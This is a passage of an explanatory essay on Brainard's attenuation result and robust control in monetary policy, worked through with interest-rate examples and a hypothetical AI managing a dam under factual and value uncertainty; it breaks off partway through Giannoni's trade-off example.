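# Brainard attenuation and robust control as models for acting under value uncertainty

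## The two results and the question they raise for an uncertain AI

Brainard attenuation is a result in the economics of policymaking. It applies when a decision-maker, typically a central bank, wants to bring some outcome to a desired level but doesn't know exactly how strongly its policy works. William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967) showed that, under certain conditions, the decision-maker should do less than its best estimates recommend. Robust control is a family of methods for choosing a policy that still performs well when the model behind it is wrong, usually by planning for the worst case. Economists adopted it from engineering, and when they first applied it to interest rates, around 2000, they found settings in which uncertainty is a reason to do more.

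Both results deal with uncertainty about how the world works. An AI system may also have to act while uncertain about what is good, or about how much one good thing matters relative to another. Whether the economists' advice helps in that case depends on details that tend to get lost when the two results are summarized as "caution" and "robustness".

### A dam and a shortage

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The river below is 60 megalitres (60 million litres) a day short of what its users need, and the AI can release extra water to make up the difference. Some of that water soaks into the riverbed or evaporates on the way. The AI's best estimate is that 0.6 of every megalitre released reaches the users.

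The instrument is what the decision-maker sets, here the extra release. The target is the outcome it wants to bring to a given level, here a shortage of zero. A loss function is a formula for how bad it is to miss the target. Economists working on these problems nearly always use the squared miss, so missing by 20 megalitres is four times as bad as missing by 10, and a surplus is as bad as a shortage of equal size. Surpluses and shortages may not be equally bad on a real river, since a flood can do more harm than a dry week.

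If the 0.6 were exact, the AI would release 100 megalitres, because 60 would arrive. This is the certainty-equivalent action, the one a decision-maker would take if it knew its best estimates were exact. *Policymaking under uncertainty* (Barlevy, 2009) expresses the same idea in its restatement of Brainard's model, where the outcome is y = x − kr. Here x is the disturbance, r is the instrument and k is the effect of each unit of the instrument. If k is known, the policymaker sets r = x/k and hits the target.

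"Less" and "more" always mean relative to the figure of 100, not relative to doing nothing. An AI attenuates its response if uncertainty leads it to release less than 100, and responds aggressively if uncertainty leads it to release more. Doing nothing means staying at the baseline, which is usually the continuation of current policy and, for the dam, is the routine flow with no extra release. An AI that goes from 100 down to 90 has attenuated but is still moving a great deal of water, whereas one that stays at the baseline leaves the whole shortage in place, at a squared loss of 3,600. Brainard's result does not justify leaving things alone, although people easily confuse that with being cautious. As Barlevy notes, the policymaker in Brainard's model always offsets at least part of the disturbance.

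### When uncertainty changes nothing

Suppose the AI is sure of the 0.6 but unsure about the weather. Rain on a tributary may leave the shortage at 50 megalitres, or a dry wind may push it to 70, and the two are equally likely. This is additive uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about influences on the outcome that do not depend on what the decision-maker does.

If the AI releases 100 megalitres, 60 arrive and it misses by 10 either way, so the average squared miss is 100. If it releases 90, 54 arrive, the misses are 4 and 16, and the average rises to 136. A release of 110 also gives 136. So the AI should release 100, just as it would if it knew the shortage would be 60. If more variable weather meant the shortage could be 40 or 80, the best release would still be 100, though the average squared miss would rise to 400.

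The average of a squared miss equals the square of the average miss plus the variance, which measures the spread of outcomes around their average. For the dam, the average squared miss is (60 − 0.6r)² plus the variance of the weather. The release r appears only in the squared term, so the AI cannot change the variance and should ignore it when choosing r. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) makes the same separation for any number of targets and instruments, provided the noise is independent of the data from which the policymaker estimates its policy's effects.

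Economists call this property certainty equivalence and credit it to Herbert Simon and Henri Theil, who proved versions of it in the 1950s. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, give the version for a decision-maker who acts repeatedly. It requires a quadratic objective, linear equations of motion, and shocks that follow a known bell-shaped distribution. (The one-day dam problem does not need the bell shape.) The decision-maker can then solve the problem as though it knew the whole future, and replace the future values in that solution with its best forecasts. More noise makes the decision-maker worse off but doesn't change what it does.

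QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically by solving one small control problem at 80 levels of noise, with standard deviations from 0 to 3. The strength of the best response is the same at every level, while the expected loss rises with the square of the standard deviation.

The theorem was convenient, and relying on it became something of a habit. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) observed that academic studies often assume policymakers act as if they were certain, and that this assumption depends on their uncertainty taking only one particular form.

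### Doubt about the release itself

Now suppose the AI knows the shortage is 60 megalitres but is unsure how much of the water it releases will reach the farm. If the riverbed is dry, 0.4 of each megalitre arrives; if it is already wet, 0.8 does. The two are equally likely, so the best estimate remains 0.6 and the certainty-equivalent release remains 100 megalitres. Uncertainty about how much the outcome changes per unit of the instrument, here the water released, is called multiplier uncertainty. Unlike uncertainty about the weather, its effect grows with the amount the AI releases. Whether the riverbed is dry makes no difference if the AI releases nothing, but changes the amount reaching the farm by 40 megalitres if it releases 100.

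How the AI should respond depends on how it judges a gamble. Under the expected-loss, or Bayesian, criterion, it chooses the action with the lowest probability-weighted average loss. Under the worst-case, or minimax, criterion, it chooses the action whose largest possible loss is smallest.

| Extra release (megalitres) | Result if 0.4 arrives | Result if 0.8 arrives | Average squared miss | Largest squared miss |
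|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 short | 60 short | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 90 | 24 short | 12 over | 360 | 576 |
| 100 | 20 short | 20 over | 400 | 400 |
| 110 | 16 short | 28 over | 520 | 784 |

The expected-loss criterion gives a release of 90, as does Brainard's formula for these numbers. The worst-case criterion gives 100, the certainty-equivalent action, because that release balances the two possible errors. The more pessimistic criterion can lead to the larger release because its pessimism is about outcomes, and a dry field is as bad as a flooded one under this loss function. If the range of possible effects extended further on the weak side than on the strong side, the worst-case release would exceed 100.

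The criteria also require different information. The AI needs probabilities for the dry and the wet riverbed to compute an average, but only a list of possibilities to find the worst case. Barlevy gives this as the main attraction of robust control for central banks, which face rare events with little precedent for judging the odds. Hansen and Sargent picture the worst-case planner as playing against a perverse nature that sees the chosen rule and then selects the model under which that rule performs worst. The worst case therefore depends on which models are on the list, and in economics somebody has to draw up that list.

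### From Fisher to robust control

The vocabulary of targets and instruments comes from work by Jan Tinbergen and Theil in the 1950s. Walter Fisher's *Estimation in the Linear Decision Model*, a 1961 working paper published in a journal in January 1962, showed that the decision with the lowest expected loss calls for different estimates from the ones statisticians usually supply. This result applies to the obvious method of choosing a policy, which is to estimate the policy's effect and put the estimate into the formula for the best policy, as the AI does when it divides 60 by 0.6. The idea is now known by Brainard's name, although his article came five years after the journal version of Fisher's paper.

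Brainard's principle owes some of its fame to Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in the mid-1990s. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports that he advised policymakers to work out the right policy while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". In *The Strategy of Monetary Policy* (1995), a talk to a business audience in Minneapolis, Blinder compared monetary policy to steering a ship, where yanking the wheel hard may put you on the rocks a year later. He called the principle extremely wise but admitted that it does not hold in general.

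Robust control reached economics late. According to Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, economists quickly adopted engineers' earlier control methods in the 1950s and 1960s, but a long dispute over whether governments should try to steer the economy at all delayed the methods for handling uncertain parameters. When Thomas Sargent (1999), Marc Giannoni (2002), and Alexei Onatski and James Stock (2002) applied such methods to monetary policy, they found cases in which an uncertain policymaker should react more strongly than a certain one. Barlevy suspects that this conflict with Brainard's result partly explains why some central bankers were unenthusiastic about robust control.

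Averaging can also lead to aggression, and worst-case planning to attenuation. The Australian discussion paper extended Brainard's approach to many periods, using a small model of the Australian economy, and found that doubt about the model's parameters made policy more active after most types of shock. It attributed this to doubt about how long shocks last, which Brainard's one-period model cannot represent. Barlevy applied the worst-case criterion to a version of Brainard's model and got attenuation.

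Montiel Olea and colleagues find that applied researchers still routinely put their estimates into the policy formula as if the estimates contained no error.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

So far we have taken the dam's shortage of 60 megalitres as given, but somebody had to decide what counts as a shortage. Suppose the farms downstream would do best with 80 extra megalitres a day, and the river's fish and wading birds with 40, because higher water floods the nests on the gravel bars. If the AI weights the two squared misses equally, the best compromise is to deliver 60. If it gives the farms three times as much weight as the wildlife, the best delivery is 70, and with the weights reversed it is 50.

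An AI that does not know which weights are right has value uncertainty, which is doubt about what is good or how much it matters. Doubt about the riverbed or the rain is factual, and a few weeks of flow-gauge readings would reduce it, but no gauge can measure how many nests a field of lucerne is worth.

Economists have mostly left this sort of doubt out of their models. In the macroeconomic problems that Montiel Olea and colleagues treat, the weights on unemployment and inflation are fixed numbers set, for example, by a legislature. Blinder, however, said that although Congress gives the Federal Reserve its goals, "maximum employment" and "stable prices" are vague, and central bank officials have to decide what they mean. He took price stability to mean that ordinary people don't think about inflation as they go about their business. He also said that the two goals conflict in the short run,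 so each decision depends partly on a judgement of their relative importance.

Doubt about facts and doubt about values can also be hard to separate. Fisher showed that to supply the best estimates for a decision, a statistician needs to know something about the decision-maker's welfare function, the formula for what the decision-maker values, because those values determine which factual errors are worth avoiding.

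An AI system represents its values, or a stand-in for them, with a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. Its designers may have written that formula without thinking of wading birds, or the AI may have inferred it from a limited record of what people chose. Waiting for somebody to settle the question amounts to choosing the baseline, because the gates are always at some setting. The crops also need water this week, and the farmers and the conservationists may never agree. Blinder argued similarly that a central bank should not wait until it sees inflation, because a change in interest rates takes two to three years to have a large effect on prices, and by then the damage is done. He was discussing forecasts and interest rates, so applying his point to a machine with unsettled values is an inference, and a weaker one where an answer is likely to come soon and the harm of delay is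 easy to undo. Blinder recommended taking a first step, watching what happens, and being ready to change course.

Suppose the AI knows exactly how much of the water it releases will arrive and what the weather will do, and is unsure only about how to weigh the farms against the birds. Should it release less than 100 megalitres, as Brainard's policymaker would, more, as in some of the robust-control papers, or exactly 100, acting on its best guess at the weights?

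## How doubt about an action's effect calls for a smaller action

Brainard's policymaker does less when unsure of an action's effect, because a larger action magnifies any error in the estimate of that effect.

Suppose inflation is heading for one percentage point above a central bank's target. The bank can raise its interest rate in quarter-point steps, and its best estimate is that each step lowers inflation by 0.2 points. This figure is realistic. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, collects estimates that a half-point change in the interest rate moves inflation after two years by 0.3 points in the United States, 0.33 in Australia and 0.51 in Britain.

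If inflation is measured in tenths of a point and the interest rate in quarter-point steps, the disturbance x is 10 and the effect k is 2, so the certainty-equivalent action is x/k = 5 steps.

### Five steps or four

Brainard's model adds two unknowns to this. In Barlevy's version, with simpler symbols, the outcome is

y = x − (k + e)r + u

Here y is the amount by which inflation misses the target, r is the number of steps, e is the error in the bank's estimate of its own effect, and u is everything else that might push inflation up or down. Both e and u average zero, the bank sees neither before it acts, and for now they are unrelated. The variance of e is s², and the loss is y².

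As at the dam, the expected loss is the squared average miss plus the variance. Since e and u average zero, the average miss is x − kr. The variance has two parts. The outcome contains e multiplied by r, which contributes s²r², and u contributes its own variance, v, whatever the bank does. So

expected loss = (x − kr)² + s²r² + v

To find the best r, differentiate with respect to r and set the result to zero:

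−2k(x − kr) + 2s²r = 0

The constant v has dropped out, which is why doubt about the weather made no difference to the dam. Collecting the terms in r gives r(k² + s²) = kx, and therefore

r = kx/(k² + s²) = x/(k + s²/k)

If s² is zero, this is the certainty-equivalent action, x/k. If s² is positive, the denominator is larger than k, so the action is smaller. It shrinks smoothly as s² grows but doesn't reach zero.

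Now suppose each step is equally likely to lower inflation by one tenth of a point or by three tenths. Measured in tenths, the average effect is still 2 and the variance s² is 1, so the best action is 10/(2 + 1/2) = 4 steps.

| Steps | Average miss | Squared average miss | Variance from e | Expected loss (without v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
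| 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | −6 | 36 | 64 | 100 |

If the bank takes five steps, inflation ends up 5 above target if policy is weak and 5 below if policy is strong. If it leaves out the fifth step, inflation ends up 6 above or 2 below. The squared miss rises from 25 to 36 in the weak case but falls from 25 to 4 in the strong case. The bank gains more in the strong case than it loses in the weak one because each step moves inflation three times as far when policy is strong.

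A bank that takes four steps expects to leave inflation a little too high. The Bank of England describes this as a conflict between bias, meaning the average miss, and uncertainty about where inflation will end up. Trying to return inflation to target faster makes a large miss more likely.

Doing nothing gives a loss of 100, four times the loss from ignoring the uncertainty and taking five steps. Central bankers still appeal to Brainard's argument, as in a Federal Reserve (2024) speech, and the better summaries include the point that acting is better than doing nothing. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, whose advice on a medicine of unknown potency was to "start with a somewhat smaller dose", which still means taking the medicine.

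### How much less

The size of the reduction depends on how large the estimated effect is relative to the doubt about it. If t is the estimated effect k divided by its standard deviation s, the best action is t²/(1 + t²) of the certainty-equivalent one. Statisticians call t the t-statistic, and Williams (2013) uses it to compare instruments in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*. In the example, t is 2, so the bank does 80% of what it would do if it were certain. At the dam, the estimated effect was 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so t was 3 and the AI released 90% of the certainty-equivalent amount.

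| t | Best action, as a share of the certainty-equivalent one | Expected loss, best action | Expected loss, certainty-equivalent action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 80 | 400 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 80% | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 90% | 10 | 11 |

The losses are for a disturbance of 10, so doing nothing gives a loss of 100 in every row. When t is 3, ignoring the uncertainty raises the expected loss by only about a tenth. When t is 1, the certainty-equivalent action is no better in expectation than doing nothing, and below 1 it is worse. Some action is still worthwhile even when t is below 1. At a t of 0.5, for example, the best action removes a fifth of the expected loss.

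*The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* shows that when policymakers are unsure of an instrument's effect, the formula calls for more of a weaker instrument only up to a point. If they knew the effect exactly, a weaker instrument would always call for more. With the disturbance at 10 and the standard deviation at 1, the best action rises from 3 steps to 4 to 5 as the estimated effect falls from 3 to 2 to 1. But if the estimate falls further, to 0.5, the best action drops back to 4, and at zero it is zero. By then there is a substantial chance that the instrument works backwards, so that raising interest rates would raise inflation, and this risk outweighs the reason for using more.

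### When the shock and the effect move together

All this assumes that e and u are unrelated, but whatever makes a policy unusually strong or weak may also make the original problem better or worse. Brainard himself pointed out this exception to his result. The Bank of England notes that his examples of it arise even in a model as simple as this one, and *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* stresses that his conservatism depends on e and u being independent.

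Let c be the covariance of k + e with u. It is positive if policy tends to be strong when an unforeseen shock pushes inflation further above target, and negative if policy tends to be weak then. The variance of the outcome now includes another term, −2cr, and the same differentiation gives

r = (kx + c)/(k² + s²)

In the interest-rate example, the best number of steps is (20 + c)/5, where c is the covariance. With a covariance of zero the bank takes 4 steps, as before. With a covariance of 5 it takes 5, the same as it would under certainty, and with 10 it takes 6. With a covariance of −5 it takes 3. When the covariance is positive, extra action works as insurance, because it tends to have more effect when the problem is worse.

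But the exception occurs only when the covariance is fairly large. The best action exceeds the certainty-equivalent one when c is greater than s²x/k, which is 5 here. A covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of e is 1. So the unforeseen shocks must have a standard deviation above 5, more than half the size of the disturbance the bank can see.

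At the dam, the correlation is probably the opposite. A drought deepens the shortage and also dries out the riverbed, so less of the released water arrives. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance of a drought. In a drought, the shortage would be 70 megalitres and 0.4 of each megalitre released would arrive. Without one, the shortage would be 50 megalitres and 0.8 of each megalitre would arrive. The AI should release 85 megalitres, less than the 90 that Brainard's basic formula gives.

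Silt could reverse this. A layer of it might seal the riverbed, so that 0.8 of the water arrives, but also block a side stream that normally feeds the farms, so that the shortage is 90. Without the silt, 0.4 of the water arrives and the shortage is 30. If the two cases are equally likely, the average shortage is still 60 and the average effect is still 0.6, but the best release is 105. An AI that followed only the advice to do less and released 90 would have an average squared miss of 180. The average squared miss would be 100 if it ignored uncertainty and released 100, and 90 if it released 105.

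Doubt about how far this period's economic problem will carry over into the next can call for a stronger response, even if the uncertain quantities are uncorrelated. Shupp (1976) found this in a model of government spending in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*. For some years economists tended to treat covariance as the only explanation for a stronger response.

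### Two instruments for one target

Tinbergen and Theil's approach assumed that the effects of policy are known, in which case a policymaker with one target needs only one instrument. Brainard's second result is that when the effects are uncertain, the policymaker should generally use every available instrument, even for a single target.

Suppose the government can also lower inflation by raising a tax in small steps. Each step has an estimated effect of 2 and a variance of 1, the same as a step in the interest rate. The errors in the two estimates are independent. If the authorities were certain of both effects, any mixture of five steps would work equally well. Under uncertainty, four interest-rate steps produce a variance of 4² × 1 = 16. Two steps of each kind have the same average effect on inflation, but the variance is only 2² + 2² = 8, because the errors partly cancel. An investor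 who splits money between two unrelated shares reduces risk in the same way.

The variance is now cheaper to bear, so the authorities can also go a little further. With r₁ steps in the interest rate and r₂ in the tax, the expected loss is

(10 − 2r₁ − 2r₂)² + r₁² + r₂²

The best choice is to move each instrument 20/9 steps, or about 2.22. Expected loss falls from 20 to 11.1. Each instrument moves much less than it would alone, but together they move 4.44 steps, which is closer to the certainty-equivalent 5.

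A less reliable instrument still has a place. If the standard deviation of the tax's effect were 2 instead of 1, the best combination would be about 3.33 interest-rate steps and 0.83 tax steps, with an expected loss of 16.7. The authorities would use the tax a quarter as much as the interest rate, but they would use it. (All of this is for one target. With several, "less" can mean different things for different targets, a case that Montiel Olea and colleagues analysed in 2026.)

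Using both instruments helps only if their errors differ at least some of the time. If both always turned out strong or weak by the same amount, splitting the work between them would leave the expected loss at 20. If one were always strong exactly when the other was weak, the authorities could hit the target every time.

Williams's paper describes a case in which the second instrument should go unused. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve had cut its interest rate almost to zero and was buying large quantities of bonds to stimulate the economy. In Williams's model, bond purchases affect the economy through the same channel as the interest rate. Any error about the strength of that channel affects both instruments, and the purchases add an error of their own. Shifting some of the stimulus from the interest rate to bond purchases therefore adds variance without offsetting any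 existing error. The central bank should use only the interest rate until it reaches zero, and then buy bonds more cautiously than it would if it knew their effect. More generally, using different tools may offer little protection if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

### Estimates for real economies

Williams estimated a small model on annual American data from 1960 to 2012 and found a t-statistic of about 2.2 for the effect of the interest rate on output. At that value, the Federal Reserve should respond to a demand shock about 83% as strongly as it would if it were certain of that effect. For bond purchases, of which there had been few, he took a t-statistic of about 1 from other research, which implies a response 50% as strong.

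The difference between the instruments matters in his simulations of the years 2013 to 2022, when much of the stimulus would have had to come from bond purchases. A policy that ignored uncertainty about effects had an expected loss of 25.4, against 14.8 for one that took it into account. The cautious policy was still a large stimulus that kept the interest rate at zero and continued bond purchases through at least 2016.

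The Federal Reserve tends to change the federal funds rate, the rate at which American banks lend to each other overnight, in a series of small steps, but economists' models usually implied that larger moves were better. In *Does the Fed Act Gradually*, Sack (1998) estimated a model of production growth, unemployment, inflation, commodity prices and the funds rate on monthly data from 1983 to 1996, then worked out the best policy with and without allowing for doubt about the model's coefficients.

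When Sack ignored uncertainty about his model's coefficients, the recommended changes in the funds rate had a standard deviation of 43.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). When he allowed for it, the standard deviation fell to 32.1. The Fed's actual changes had a standard deviation of 28.3, so this uncertainty could account for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the first recommendations and the Fed's actions. In simulations where the coefficients were uncertain, the policy that ignored the uncertainty produced a loss 12% higher than the Fed's own rule did, and the policy that allowed for it produced a loss 6% lower.

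Sack's policymaker is cautious in a slightly different sense from Brainard's. In the basic model, variance is lowest when the policymaker does nothing, whereas in Sack's it is lowest when the Fed follows its historical rule. That rule produced the data, and forecasts from past data are most accurate for conditions like those already observed, so the Fed knows comparatively little about how the economy would respond to a policy it has never tried.

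In the one-period formula, if the uncertain part of the variance is s²(r − r₀)², where r₀ is the customary response, the best action is a weighted average of r₀ and the certainty-equivalent action. With the numbers used above, the weights are 20% and 80%. A central bank that usually takes 3 steps should take 4.6. One that usually takes 7 should take 5.4, which is more than the 5 it would choose if it were certain. So uncertainty leads the Fed to make small moves partly because it has made small moves before, and the same reasoning could favour drastic action at an institution with a history of it.

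Bank of England staff applied Sack's method to Britain, using data from 1980 to 1997. After a shock to output, the best first response was about 1.5 times as large when they ignored doubt about the coefficients as when they allowed for it. Within two or three quarters, the cumulative responses were similar. Much of the caution in these estimates therefore involves spreading about the same total response over a longer period, which a one-period model cannot capture.

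Other economists found much less attenuation. Rudebusch (2001), in *Is The Fed Too Timid*, started from the same puzzle as Sack but studied Taylor rules, simple formulas that set the interest rate according to inflation and output. Estimates of these rules from historical data showed that the Fed had reacted moderately, while the best rules in economists' models were often far more vigorous. Uncertainty about the coefficients explained little of this difference. The San Francisco Fed (2005) described the effects of this uncertainty in Rudebusch's model as "essentially negligible" and less important than those of unreliable data. Williams cites another study, by Andrew Levin and colleagues, that found attenuation of only about 10%.

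The attenuation formula partly explains this. Attenuation depends on the square of the t-statistic, so it shrinks quickly as an estimate becomes more precise. According to Williams, published t-statistics for the effect of interest rates tend to be around 3, including in work by Rudebusch and Lars Svensson. At that level, a central bank should do 90% of what it would do if it were certain, and policymakers could easily overlook the difference among the other things they argue about.

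The choice of model also affects the recommended policy. Söderström (1999) compared two versions of the same empirical model, one with restrictions on its coefficients and one without. The recommended interest rates were less volatile in the unrestricted version even before Söderström allowed for uncertainty about its coefficients, and allowing for it brought them very close to actual Federal Reserve policy. Fixing some of a model's coefficients removes uncertainty about them from the calculation, so a small estimate of attenuation may partly reflect the model's restrictions.

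In some models, the effects of different kinds of uncertainty can also cancel. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* shows this with a simple economy in which part of each shock persists into the next period. In the first case, the persistence is known, but the estimate of policy's effect is only as large as its standard deviation (a t-statistic of 1). Averaging over a thousand random draws gives a best policy that is more cautious than one that ignores the uncertainty. When the effect is certain and the persistence is uncertain, the best policy is more aggressive. An economy with both kinds of uncertainty could show little net change even if each was large, so slight attenuation doesn't prove that policymakers know their instruments' effects well.

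Published figures may also understate the uncertainty. Williams points out that standard errors do not account for the choices researchers make in settling on a sample and a specification, or for journals' tendency to publish clear results. Some newer estimates also combine the data with prior assumptions that may have little support but make the results look more precise. If the published t-statistic were 3 but the true one were 2, the appropriate reduction would be 20% instead of 10%.

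Assuming too much uncertainty can also make policy worse. In Williams's simulations, if the true standard deviations were less than 60% of his estimates, the policy designed for uncertainty did worse than the one that ignored it. To apply Brainard's formula, a policymaker therefore needs a reasonable estimate of s², but for a new instrument there may be no data to base it on. The Bank of England paper *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty* describes a committee in this position. It had two tools for protecting the financial system that nobody had used for that purpose before, and it could not directly observe the stability it was supposed to maintain.

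## How planning for the worst case can call for a larger action

A policymaker who cannot estimate s² can still use robust control, which needs only a list of the ways the model could be wrong. The policymaker then chooses a rule, a formula for setting the instrument in every situation, such as raising the interest rate by 1.5 points for every point of inflation.

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, recount that control theorists found their policies sometimes performed much worse than they should have, because the theorists had taken their models to be correct. From the mid-1970s they responded by designing policies for a whole set of models close to the original. Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, give the example of an engineer programming a rocket. The engineer can make it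 hit the target exactly if the equations of motion are right, at the risk of sending it completely astray if they are wrong. Alternatively, the engineer can make it come very close whether or not the equations are right.

### A game against an imagined opponent

Economists describe worst-case planning as a game in which an imagined opponent sees the decision-maker's rule and then picks the most damaging model from an allowed set. Giordani and Söderlind call this opponent an "evil agent", and Tetlow and von zur Muehlen call it "malevolent nature" in *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*. Hansen and Sargent describe it as a computational device for finding a robust rule. If the allowed set contains only the decision-maker's own model, the opponent has no choice to make, and the game reduces to ordinary planning.

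The simplest allowed set is a range for a named parameter. A central bank may trust its equations but know only that raising the interest rate by one step lowers inflation by between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. Economists call this structured uncertainty. Under unstructured uncertainty, the bank doubts the whole model. The equations may leave out a variable, get the delays wrong, or treat a curved relationship as a straight line, and the bank can't say which. The opponent may then choose any probability distribution for the outcomes that stays close to the one the bank's model implies.

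Hansen and Sargent measure closeness by relative entropy. For each possible outcome, take the ratio of its probability under the opponent's model to its probability under the bank's, and then take the logarithm. Relative entropy is the average of that logarithm when the opponent's model generates the outcomes:

relative entropy = E[log(p_opponent / p_bank)]

Relative entropy is zero if the two models agree and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If the bank believes that shocks follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, and the opponent moves the mean to v, the relative entropy is v²/2. In Hansen and Sargent's version of the game, the opponent may distort the model by any amount but incurs a penalty proportional to relative entropy.

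Suppose inflation is heading for 10 tenths of a point above target, and each unit of the instrument lowers it by exactly one tenth. Moving the instrument r units also does some harm, which adds r² to the loss. If the bank trusts its model, it minimizes (10 − r)² + r² and chooses 5 units. It leaves half the disturbance in place because, beyond 5 units, the added harm from moving the instrument outweighs the benefit of lower inflation.

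The opponent can now move the mean of the unforeseen shock from zero to v, at a penalty of 3v², which is six times the relative entropy. If the bank leaves a gap of g = 10 − r between the disturbance and its action, the opponent maximizes (g + v)² − 3v² by choosing v = g/2, so a larger gap leads it to shift the mean further. Substituting this v gives 1.5g², and the bank now minimizes 1.5(10 − r)² + r². Its best action rises from 5 units to 6.

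Noisier shocks make the bank's best response even stronger. A given shift in the mean is harder to detect among larger shocks, so it has a lower relative entropy and carries a smaller penalty for the opponent. If the variance of the shocks doubles, the penalty for a shift halves and the bank's best action rises to 7.5 units. A decision-maker who trusted the model would ignore that variance, as the AI at the dam ignored the weather. Giordani and Söderlind make the same point about the general case, in which the opponent concentrates its distortions where large random errors hide them best.

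In this example, the opponent can only add to the deviation that the bank leaves uncorrected. If the opponent could instead distort the instrument's effect, a larger action would let it cause a larger error, which is why the worst-case criterion can also lead to caution in Brainard's own model.

The size of the penalty reflects how wrong the bank thinks its model could be. With a very high penalty, the bank returns to 5 units. As the penalty falls towards v², the best action rises towards 10 units. Below v², the opponent could do unlimited damage whatever the bank did. Hansen and Sargent suggest setting the penalty by asking how easily a statistician could tell the bank's model from the opponent's distorted version. In their example, the statistician has 147 observations, generated either by Laurence Ball's model of an open economy or by a distorted version of it. At one of their settings,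 the statistician picks the wrong model a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss. They think it reasonable for a central bank to guard against errors that are this hard to detect.

Giordani and Söderlind point out that the opponent can imitate wrong coefficients, correlated shocks and nonlinear relationships, because its distortion can depend on the present and past state of the economy. The researcher therefore has only one number to choose, the penalty on the distortion. They regard this as a drawback for anyone worried about a particular parameter, since the opponent will distort the model wherever that does the most harm.

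### Shocks that may last longer than expected

Sargent (1999) used Ball's model to ask what a policymaker should do if the model's errors might be correlated over time, and found that the best policy became more aggressive. Barlevy explains why with a simpler model in which the policymaker doubts only one parameter, the persistence of shocks. The policymaker knows the effect of its instrument exactly, and Barlevy sets that effect to one:

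y_t = x_t − r_t

x_t = ρx_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ρ is the share of one period's disturbance that carries over into the next, and ε is a new shock. If ρ is 0.7, a disturbance of 10 leaves an average of 7 in the next period and 4.9 in the one after. The policymaker must act before it sees the current disturbance, so it responds to the previous one by the rule r_t = ax_{t−1}, where the coefficient a is fixed. If it knew ρ, it would set a equal to ρ and offset everything it expected to carry over.

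Suppose it knows only that ρ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The certainty benchmark is the midpoint, 0.70, and at first sight there is no reason to leave it, because the policymaker would be wrong by 0.2 at either end. But the error in a gets multiplied by the disturbance, and disturbances are larger when they last, since new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. If the new shocks have a variance of 1, the variance of x is 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.33 when ρ is 0.5 and 5.26 when it is 0.9. The policymaker can do nothing about the new shocks. Apart from them, the average squared miss is

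(ρ − a)²/(1 − ρ²)

| Response to last period's disturbance (a) | Extra loss if ρ = 0.5 | Extra loss if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.053 | 0.211 |
| 0.766 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 0.80 | 0.120 | 0.053 |
| 0.90 | 0.213 | 0 |

The opponent will pick whichever end is worse, so the policymaker raises a until the two are equally bad. That happens when (0.9 − a)/√0.19 = (a − 0.5)/√0.75, so a is about 0.77. After a disturbance of 10, the policymaker offsets 7.7 instead of 7, and its largest extra loss falls by more than half. If it raised a to 0.90, as though the most persistent shocks were certain, it would overreact so badly to short-lived ones that its worst case would be slightly worse than with the midpoint response of 0.7.

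The best response is well above the midpoint of the range when the upper limit is close to 1, the value at which disturbances never fade. With a range from 0.5 to 0.99, the midpoint is 0.745 and the best response is about 0.92. This gap disappears if the range is centred on zero, because shocks that tend to reverse themselves are then as likely to build up variance as shocks that continue. Barlevy also shows that a policymaker who averaged over a symmetric range of positive values would go above the midpoint too, so the result doesn't depend on pessimism.

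Sargent's own exercise was more complicated. His policymaker cared about more than one variable and allowed for shocks with a nonzero average. The range of possible errors was also asymmetric, because it depended on which processes the data could distinguish from the original model. Barlevy keeps one of Sargent's restrictions, that a cannot change over time, so the policymaker never learns the persistence of shocks from watching them. A real central bank would learn something and could narrow its range.

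When the bank doubts its whole model, the opponent exploits the same weakness even though nobody has specified it in advance. Hansen and Sargent break down the loss in Ball's model by the frequency of the fluctuations that cause it, and the slowest fluctuations contribute most. The opponent therefore makes the shocks correlated over time, whereas Ball treats them as unrelated from one period to the next. The central bank's best response is to move interest rates more aggressively, so that the effects of a run of bad shocks accumulate less. The resulting robust rules do worse than the ordinary rule if Ball's model is right and better if the feared errors are real.

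### A trade-off that may be worse than expected

Giannoni (2002) arrived at aggressive policy from a different doubt. Here the policymaker knows how long shocks last but is unsure how they affect the economy, and therefore how much of one goal it must give up to get closer to another. In Barlevy's simplified version, a central bank wants both inflation, π, and the output gap, y, to be zero. The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain. One equation connects them:

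π = λy + x

The shock x might be a jump in the price of oil. The slope λ is the amount by which inflation falls when the bank holds output down by one more unit. If the bank gives its two targets equal weight, the loss is π² + y². With a shock of 10, y equals (π − 10)/λ, and the loss is lowest when

π = 10/(1 + λ²)

A bank that knew the slope was 1 would therefore let inflation rise to 5 and push output 5 below its sustainable level, for a loss of 50.

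Suppose instead that the slope could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The bank must choose a level of inflation before it learns the slope, and output then has to fall by whatever amount the slope requires.

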